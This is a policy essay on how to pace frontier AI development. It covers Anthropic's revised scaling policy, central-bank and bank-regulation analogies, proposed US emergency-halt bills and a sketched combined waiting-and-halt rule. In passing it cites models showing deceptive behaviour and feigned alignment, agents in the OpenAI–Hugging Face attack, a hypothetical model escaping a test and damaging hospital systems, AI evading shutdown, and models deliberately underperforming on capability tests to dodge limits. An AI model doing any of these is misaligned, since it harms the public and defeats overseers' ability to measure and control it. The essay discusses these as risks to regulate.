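Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic's models reached a level of capability before the matching protections were ready, the company would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

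The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but more demanding ones, such as security that could keep a state from stealing its models, are now only recommendations. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

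The main reason it gives is competition. If one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies haven't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also cites a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for protections that no company could achieve alone.

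The ambiguity of the thresholds seems to have been new to Anthropic, but the competition problem was not. Williams and Freund trace an exception for it back to the first version, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The competition problem fits Kydland and Prescott better, because the promise did much of its good early, by encouraging other companies to publish similar policies, while most of its burden was still to come.

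The promise may also have distorted the measurements. Williams and Freund note that the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could lead to a pause. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, has described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This will seldom happen while the leading companies are only a few months apart. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. This depends on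 knowing a lot about rivals' protections, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information.

### What the critics replied

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which other people relied. Hardly any of them wanted the company to pause merely because it had said it would. Some people who worried about AI had accepted further development because it came with a commitment to stop. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company had used the policy to bind itself against later temptation.

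Habryka also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right. He sees no contradiction, because holding people to account for a broken promise makes the next promise more credible. The company correctly says in its defence that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise its maker can revise at will should not have reassured anyone much.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks, and that no report will alarm the public the way a pause would have.

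The policy had loosened in smaller ways before. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of changes that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, a delay it considered a minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. On 14 May 2025, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand, a change it called minor. It began applying that level to its models the same month. Both changes may be sensible, but each made a requirement easier to meet at about the time it began to bind.

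The thresholds have also moved since February. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI research threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which puts the company close to meeting the second criterion. Crossing the threshold would call for more monitoring, security research and reporting, but not for a pause unless one of the two conditions about competitors also held.

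Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, nine months after dropping its promise to stop. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company announced the delay eleven days after its record $81 billion stock market debut. thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks on one training run probably falls short of that, but it's more than a strict cynic would have predicted.

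Anthropic also met one of its new goals early. The goal was an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that dated goals can work without a threat to enforce them. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach, judged the result itself, and gave up no models to meet it.

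### Thresholds that models have already passed

Some supporters of a pause draw a stronger conclusion from this record. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", which would hold companies to what a sensible person would have written a few years ago. In 2020, such a person might have said that development should pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both. These supporters argue that companies should therefore stop until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place.

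One real weakness of triggers is that people get used to each new capability by the time it arrives. Behaviour that would have sounded alarming in advance is then treated as another result in a technical report. Someone drafting a trigger in 2020 would probably not have considered the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident acceptable.

But someone drafting a retroactive commitment already knows which thresholds models have passed and can choose among them. People in 2020 might also have picked conditions that turned out to matter little. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger protections. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require those protections, and it changed the threshold to trigger further tests instead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether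 the company had learned more about the risk or had weakened its commitment.

If a company had explained in 2023 why a threshold mattered and what evidence would show that it didn't, critics could check a later change against that explanation. A retroactive commitment comes without that earlier explanation, so it works better as a challenge to people who have changed their minds than as a rule for deciding when to stop.

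### The Federal Reserve tries a date and then a threshold

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used both dates and triggers in its promise to keep its main interest rate near zero. It had cut the rate to that level in December 2008 and wanted people to believe it would stay there, so that they would borrow and spend more. The promise is a standard case of time inconsistency because it helps during the slump, but once the economy recovers, the bank may prefer to raise rates earlier than promised to hold down inflation.

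In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates low at least until mid-2013. It moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012, and to mid-2015 that September. In *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound on Medium- and Longer-Term Interest Rates* (2014), Eric Swanson and John Williams found that before the August 2011 announcement, forecasters had generally expected the first rate rise within two to five quarters. After it, they expected to wait at least seven.

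However, the public could not tell from a date what the bank would do if the economy changed. In December 2012, with unemployment at 7.7 percent, the Federal Reserve switched to a threshold. It said it would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead and that long-term inflation expectations stayed steady. It considered this consistent with its earlier date of mid-2015.

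Unemployment fell much faster than that, partly because some people had stopped looking for work. It had reached 6.7 percent by February 2014, while inflation remained below the 2 percent goal. The Federal Reserve didn't think the economy was ready for higher rates, so in March 2014 it dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. Narayana Kocherlakota, the only committee member to vote against the change, thought the new wording weakened the credibility of the Fed's inflation goal. In April unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, more than a year ahead of the old date. The Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

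Strictly speaking, the Federal Reserve broke no promise. It had said it would keep rates low "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above the threshold, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, had stressed that crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically trigger a rate rise. The episode didn't test the bank's resolve much either, because inflation was so low that it wanted to keep rates down anyway. The measure itself failed, because unemployment had seemed a good summary of the economy's health in 2012 but no longer was 15 months later. AI capability scores could lose their meaning faster.

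### Banks that crossed the line too late

American law on failing banks contains a much stronger trigger. In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system designed to take away much of the regulators' freedom to wait.

The system sorts banks by their capital, which is what they own minus what they owe. As a bank's capital falls through a series of thresholds, the law requires stronger measures. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, although they can extend the deadline.

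The 2008 financial crisis tested the system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluated it in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). Use of the system had grown tenfold since 2008, but every bank that went through it because of falling capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

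Regulators had generally taken the steps the law prescribed, so the main problem was again the measure that triggered those steps, in this case a bank's reported capital. Reported capital falls only when a bank recognises its losses, which can be long after it made the bad loans. The auditors recommended that regulators consider earlier signals, such as the quality of a bank's assets or how concentrated its lending was. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital category when it failed in 2023.

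A trigger with severe consequences also gives people a reason to tamper with the measure. In May 2008 a federal regulator let the California savings bank IndyMac count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category for capital. The bank failed in July, costing the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic describes a milder form of the same problem.

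### What helps a commitment hold

| Commitment | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Dates | Legislators postponed them by 12 to 16 months |
| Anthropic's promise to stop | Indicator trigger | The company withdrew it before reaching the higher thresholds |
| Federal Reserve's promise of low rates | Dates, then an indicator threshold | The bank extended the date twice, then dropped the threshold just before unemployment reached it |
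| Prompt corrective action | Indicator trigger | Regulators mostly acted as required, but after losses had built up |

The four cases suggest that dates and triggers fail differently, though they are too few to show which people break more often. Everyone can see when a legislature postpones a date, but a trigger can fail without anyone openly breaking a promise, because someone redefines the threshold, judges that a model hasn't quite crossed it, or relies on a measure that changes too late. Governments have also moved dates earlier, as they did under the Montreal Protocol and the tanker rules.

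Prompt corrective action, which had the force of law, came closest to working as written. Officials had to act unless they could justify an exception. The European dates also took effect automatically, so opponents needed a new law to stop them, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal. An automatic response puts the work on whoever wants to avoid it. It also makes tampering with the measurement more tempting, as at IndyMac, so the person who takes the measurement shouldn't be the one the result would hurt.

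Anthropic's policy had no such separation. The company tested its own models, decided what the results meant and could change the rules. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

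How early a measure gives warning matters as much as how honestly it is reported. Bank capital and AI incidents both give late warning, while capability tests and records of how companies use their computing power can give it earlier.

Officials must also stand to lose something by weakening a rule. In the earlier example, halting the unprepared company costs the country $6 billion and giving way costs $4 billion, so officials will keep the promise only if they would lose more than the equivalent of $2 billion by breaking it. A law could make that loss political by requiring a recorded vote, published reasons and several months' notice before anyone weakened a limit, while allowing officials to tighten it quickly. The Montreal Protocol's voting rules also favored tightening limits over weakening them.

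Whether a commitment holds also depends on how much it requires at once. A promise to stop may go untested for years and then require a very large sacrifice at once, from people who may not have made the promise. A 14-day wait requires a small sacrifice with every new model, and the temptation to break it shrinks as the end approaches. A company that has kept ten such waits, with outsiders checking, has given some evidence that it will keep the next, but much less evidence about whether it would accept a year-long stop.

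## Standby powers and a combined rule

A company that has complied with ten short pauses may still refuse a long one, so a government that might need a long pause must have the power to order it. Standby authority is a legal power that legislators grant in advance for officials to use only under stated conditions. Legislators can debate its limits before an incident, and officials can then act within days of one. Without it, officials would have to wait for Congress to pass a law during the crisis.

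A standby power can support either kind of pacing rule. Under a fixed schedule, it lets an official lengthen a waiting period that turns out to be too short. It also gives an incident trigger the legal force to stop work. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, makes the general case for governments to prepare to regulate by building strong institutions, giving them flexible powers and making sure they can get information from companies. According to the essay, this should burden companies very little, which is plausible as long as nobody uses the powers.

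The other half of the case is Leicht's warning in November that policymakers who haven't worked out how to pace development will adopt a flawed version. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* already describes policymakers turning to "blunt, reactive measures such as data-centre moratoriums". A ban on new data centres would do little about a dangerous model that a company has already trained, and it would hurt customers as much as it hurt capability research.

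An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included emergency powers to deal with imminent AI threats, according to thezvi's *RTFB*. In 2026, members of Congress began writing such powers into their own bills.

### Who can order a stop, and on what evidence

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, contains the most detailed of these powers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who has since revised it. The July text lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary, a political appointee, could therefore restrict a model against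 the advice of the government's own specialist, or decline to restrict one when the specialist recommends it.

The Secretary could act on a test result, before anyone is hurt, because "imminent" covers risks that are present or impending. The threshold for harm, the same as in California's SB 53, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

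According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after certain incidents. These include ten deaths, $100 million of economic damage, a loss of control, or an AI's attempt to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, but it would plausibly have counted as a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would instead have had to find that OpenAI's agents still posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The attack had wound down about nine days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it, so the Secretary would have had to base that finding on what the same agents, or better ones, might do next.

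Neither bill lists fast progress as a reason to act, which is a serious gap for a rule meant to limit speed. If AI began to improve itself faster than anyone could follow, the Secretary of Commerce would still need to tie that speed to one of the listed incidents before acting.

Drafters also have to choose whether a restriction starts automatically or requires a decision. A count of deaths or a sum of money can start one automatically, because other people can check it. "Imminent catastrophic risk" can't serve as an automatic trigger, and both American bills leave the choice to a cabinet secretary. A law could combine the two methods, with a short automatic halt after a confirmed event and a decision about any longer halt.

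### What an order stops and how it ends

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can cover all or part of a model's development and use. For example, it could bar a company from using a model for AI research but let customers keep using it, or allow use only with stated safeguards. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that clause, a company could avoid the order by training a second model to imitate the restricted one.

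The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower but requires more of companies beforehand. They would have to be technically able to stop running a covered model, cut off users and shut the system down. This requirement is worth including in any pacing law, because an order to stop is of little use if the company has never tested how to stop. But the bill gives no power over training, and an order under it has no fixed end date.

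The FRONTIER Act sets fairly strict time limits. The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. It then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary has to justify the order at that hearing (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If the written finding stands, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days. A developer could therefore face 135 days of restriction before the Secretary needed a new finding, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

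Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, it would apparently never get ordinary judicial review, though the developer might have lost a large part of a model generation because of it. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

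Each order must state the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must end the order once the developer meets those criteria or the danger passes, and must respond within 14 days when a developer asks for it to be lifted. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, or $900 million for one violation that continues for 90 days. The richest companies might be able to afford that, so the penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations is probably the stronger deterrent.

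In June, Anthropic published a framework, alongside an essay by Amodei, that asked for a government power to "block or deter" the release of models posing a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The government would have to go to court before using this power. The framework covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and proposed fines tied to global revenue. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also said that more aggressive measures might be necessary fairly soon, and that governments should lay the foundations for a faster response without yet going further.

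According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill that leaked in October would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

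Court review protects a company from a president who wants to punish it, and Hashim accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear such a president. But review takes time when speed matters most. If AI's potential for damage doubled every three months, it would grow by about a quarter during a 30-day court case. A law could instead let an order take effect at once and lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. The developer would lose two weeks to a mistaken order, but the public would not have to wait for a hearing.

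Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the leaked draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) links this promise to safety advocates' anger. The blocking power in Amodei's November essay also covers internal training and is much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the leaked draft.

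### Approval, growth limits and Europe's power

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reports. This reverses the default, since a model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. The requirement would be a strong check on release, but it would do little to pace AI development unless the law also covered internal use.

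The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a power over the speed of AI development. According to Transformer, it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and are still writing the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and says states could adopt stronger protections.

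Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the act in January 2027 and the growth limits were among those measures, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's full-speed path to AI that outperforms top experts also takes 18 months. A new regulator needs some time to hire people and write rules, but a drafter could shorten the delay by putting a simple limit, such as a fixed waiting period, in the statute and leaving only the refinements to the regulator.

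The European Union already has a standby power. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office can demand documents and test a model itself, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. If its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

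The power to take a model off the European market is a considerable threat to a company that wants European customers. But it doesn't stop the developer from using the model for research in California, so it affects sales much more than the pace of development.

| Law or proposal | Who acts | What justifies action | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | Breach of the rules, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Availability on the European market |
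| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release and internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident | Operation of a model and access to it |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of approval, or danger | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, outline | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Serious and immediate danger, for the emergency power | Dangerous models; separately, fast growth in capability |
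| Anthropic's June framework | Government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm in four areas | Release |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | Release or use |

### Whether the government could act already

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to pace AI today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". In their simplest option, the government would order companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers, leaving none to train new ones. Auditors would have little to interpret, since almost any large training run would break the rule. Lifland and colleagues add that preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly.

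This claim is convincing about enforcement but doubtful about law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for powers a president could use without Congress. They considered export controls, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising, but thought a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

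A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase factory output, so using it to reduce data centres' output would reverse its purpose. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had read it that way. The commenter estimates that ordinary rule-making would take an agency one to two years, and the agency could then lose in court.

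Other readers replied that the government had restrained AI companies in 2026 without a new law. Politico does report abrupt White House restrictions on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the process created by the June executive order "expressly voluntary". The order allows up to 30 days for a review, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks how long a review can really last and what happens when the time runs out.

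A determined president could probably slow a company down for a while, and a frightened company might not sue. An industry-wide limit that lasted for months would have a much weaker legal basis. Informal pressure also has no stated condition for ending it, and a president could apply it to one company and spare its competitor. For anyone who fears arbitrary power over AI, the relevant comparison is therefore between a standby law and the pressure that already exists.

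### Powers that never end

American presidents have a poor record of giving up emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The oldest emergency still in effect dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year since.

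Elizabeth Goitein, in *The Alarming Scope of the President's Emergency Powers* (2019), counted thirty emergencies in force and found that Congress had not met once in the National Emergencies Act's first forty years to vote on ending any. Ending an emergency also became harder after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress end one without the president's signature. When Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency over the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it.

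An expiry date isn't enough if the person who holds the power can renew it with a notice. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding based on current facts for each renewal, and a court can review it, but the same Secretary makes every finding. Members of Congress have proposed a stricter rule for national emergencies, under which most would end after 30 days unless both chambers approved them. An AI law could let the Secretary renew a halt once or twice and leave anything longer to Congress.

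The comparison with national emergencies probably exaggerates the danger of an endless halt. Most long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, who have little support in Congress. A halt on AI development would restrict some of the richest companies in the country, and they would fight every renewal.

### Abuse and disuse

Abuse is harder to rule out. An official could halt a company that had criticised the president, or find that a favoured company's model was safe enough. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act requires a written factual basis, notice to Congress within three days and publication of each final order. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials followed that clause honestly, they would have to issue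 orders that a court could examine instead of applying informal pressure. But an official could give some other reason, such as trade or espionage, and claim that the clause didn't apply.

Westover's point that uniform limits leave less room for favouritism is a good reason to rely mainly on a standing rule and keep individual orders for emergencies.

Regulators may also leave a power unused. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Federal Reserve restrict a large bank that poses a "grave threat" to financial stability, provided two-thirds of a council of regulators agree. The Federal Reserve never used this power in the law's first fifteen years. Perhaps no bank posed such a threat, or perhaps the possibility of restrictions was enough to deter banks from taking dangerous risks. Officials may also have been reluctant to declare a giant bank dangerous. An official who halts a leading AI company would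 risk a fall in share prices and accusations of helping China, and could never prove that the halt had prevented anything.

Making the first step automatic reduces this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a grave incident there is an 80 percent chance that the regulator hears of it in time, a 50 percent chance that the responsible official then orders a halt, and a 90 percent chance that the order withstands any court challenge. The halt then happens 36 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). If the law imposes the first halt without waiting for the official, the figure doubles to 72 percent. However, the law would also impose a halt after some incidents where a sensible official would not have ordered one.

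### A combined rule

The following rule illustrates how a schedule, an indicator, an incident trigger and a standby power might work together. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are at least as arbitrary as those in the proposals it draws on.

- Each new model that advances the frontier waits 60 days before its developer may use it for capability research.
- The wait becomes 120 days when measured progress passes a set rate. It returns to 60 only on evidence that the regulator has specified in advance, and a quiet period without incidents doesn't count as evidence.
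- After a grave incident, all frontier companies stop training and capability research for 30 days. A grave incident here means ten deaths, $100 million of damage or a loss of control over a model, once an independent panel has confirmed the facts.
- The halt ends after 30 days unless the regulator renews it for another 30 with published findings.

During a halt, customers and safety researchers keep their access to existing models, apart from the model involved in the incident.

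None of the American bills contains the whole rule. The FRONTIER Act could provide something like the halt, but only for one developer at a time and only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The standing wait would need a separate provision, such as the one Amodei proposes. The SAFE AI Act's growth limits might support the longer wait.

The cases below cover 18 months of 30 days each, or 540 days. They assume at first that a wait adds its full length to each generation of models, which overstates the delay.

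### When generations quietly shorten

Suppose AI speeds up research until a new generation takes two months, and nothing goes visibly wrong. Recent release data gives that figure some support. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, though many releases are smaller steps than a generation.

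Without a rule, the company builds nine generations in 18 months (540 days at 60 days each). The 60-day wait cuts this to 4.5, and a 120-day wait cuts it to three. There is no incident, so the halt never takes effect. A law that relied on incidents alone would therefore have allowed all nine generations, as would a law that took 18 months to start.

The longer wait takes effect only if someone notices the acceleration. If the regulator needed six months to confirm it, the company would complete 1.5 generations under the 60-day wait and two more under the 120-day wait. The total of 3.5 is half a generation more than if the regulator had confirmed the acceleration immediately. Slow confirmation does limited damage because the standing wait is already in force.

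The rule can also hide the pace of development it is supposed to measure. Before the rule, a generation took four months. Once a generation takes only two months to develop, the 60-day wait brings the time between models back to four, so a regulator who counted the days between new models would see no change and leave the wait alone. If the regulator lengthened the wait to 120 days, a new model would appear only every six months. Progress would then look slow, and the company could ask for a shorter wait by citing a delay that the wait itself had caused.

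The regulator therefore has to subtract the waiting periods before comparing speeds. The result is still approximate, because staff keep working with older models during a wait. A better check is how much each new model speeds up AI research, because a waiting period doesn't change that. This is one of the four measurements Kaplan would track.

The delay is also shorter than the wait itself because the company can keep doing research with its older model. If research goes half as fast with the old model as with the new one, a 60-day wait adds only 30 days to a two-month generation, and the company completes six generations in 18 months. With a 120-day wait, it could finish developing the next model just as the wait ended, and would complete 4.5 generations in the same period. The longer wait therefore halves the pace, rather than cutting it to a third as it would if research stopped during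 the wait.

A company that wanted to avoid the wait would probably start by exploiting its definition. It could split one large advance into five small updates and describe each as too minor to count. After an update or two, annawang's test would catch this, because it compares a new model with the last one to complete its wait. The company could also have the new model teach an older one that had finished waiting, then use the improved older model for research. To cover this, the rule could copy the FRONTIER Act's clause on modified models and models trained on another's outputs. To avoid the 120-day wait, the company could have a model deliberately underperform on its tests, or leave the model formally unfinished so that nobody measured it. Auditors who could see how the company used its computing power would be most likely to notice.

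### After a grave incident

Now suppose generations still take four months. The 60-day wait extends each to 180 days, so the company would complete 3 generations rather than 4.5 in 18 months. On day 200, one of its models escapes from a test and disables computers at several hospitals, causing $300 million of damage.

The standing wait can't prevent this because it restricts only capability research, so the response depends on the halt. If the company takes ten days to understand what has happened and three to report it, and the panel needs two to confirm it, the halt starts after 15 days, compared with a response lag of 57 days in the earlier example. If damage potential doubles every three months, it would grow by about 12 percent in 15 days and by more than half in 57.

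Thirty days is very little time for an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, a halt that started on day 15 would have expired on day 45, one day before METR published its report. The regulator would need preliminary findings, perhaps by the twenty-fifth day of the halt, or the halt would end before anyone knew what had happened. If those findings justify one renewal, the industry loses 60 days in total, and the company completes about 2.7 generations instead of three (480/180).

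If a halt expires by default, a company can try to outlast it by handing over its records slowly. Even if the company isn't stalling, the halt might expire before investigators finish, since they may have thousands of transcripts to read. The rule could extend the halt for any company that withheld records while letting its competitors resume work. This would be a strong deterrent in a race where a few weeks' delay matters.

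The company could also disclose an incident at the start of a 60-day wait, so that the halt would overlap with the wait and delay the company much less. Pausing every wait during a halt removes this advantage. A company might still try to keep the damage estimate at $95 million, just below the threshold, so the panel that judges the facts shouldn't depend on the company's figures.

A Secretary who wanted a longer halt could also cheat, by publishing vague findings and renewing the halt indefinitely. The rule should therefore require the Secretary to name the fault in the findings, explain why it could happen again and state what would show that the company had fixed it. After the second renewal, Congress should have to approve any further ones.

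### After a false alarm

In the third case, generations again take four months, and on day 200 a company's agents appear to break into a bank. The panel confirms a loss of control and the halt begins. Three weeks later, investigators find that a human criminal with stolen passwords had directed the agents throughout.

The halt lapses after 30 days because the regulator has nothing to publish that would justify a renewal. The company completes 2.8 generations instead of three. Chinese developers, if they did not slow down, would gain a month on American developers. One such mistake in 18 months is tolerable, but three a year would stop frontier research for a quarter of the time, and the law would probably not last.

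A rival company or a hostile government could also stage an incident to stop American research for a month. The panel's two-day check would catch only a clumsy hoax. A longer check would catch more but would delay every genuine halt. Letting the panel cancel a halt as soon as the facts change would at least reduce the harm a hoax could do.

A mistake in the indicator slows the company for longer than a false incident does. Suppose that one unusually good model pushes measured progress over the set rate, so from day 180 the wait rises to 120 days and each generation takes 240 days. If the regulator hasn't gathered enough evidence to restore the shorter wait by the end of the 18 months, the company completes 2.5 generations. It loses half a generation, about three times as much as it loses to the false incident, because a halt ends automatically but the longer wait remains until the regulator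 restores the shorter one.

| Case over 18 months | Without a rule | 60-day wait only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations shorten to two months | 9 | 4.5 | 3, or 3.5 if confirmation takes six months |
| Grave incident, halt renewed once | 4.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| False incident, halt lapses | 4.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| False indicator, longer wait remains | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Companies would have a legitimate reason to seek relief from a mistaken 120-day wait, but a dishonest company could abuse the same procedure. It might commission ten studies of its own progress and submit only the two that showed the least. Registering each study before it begins and publishing all the results would make this harder. The regulator should also have to answer within a fixed time. Otherwise, an understaffed regulator could leave a mistaken limit in force for months because it hadn't read the evidence against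 it.
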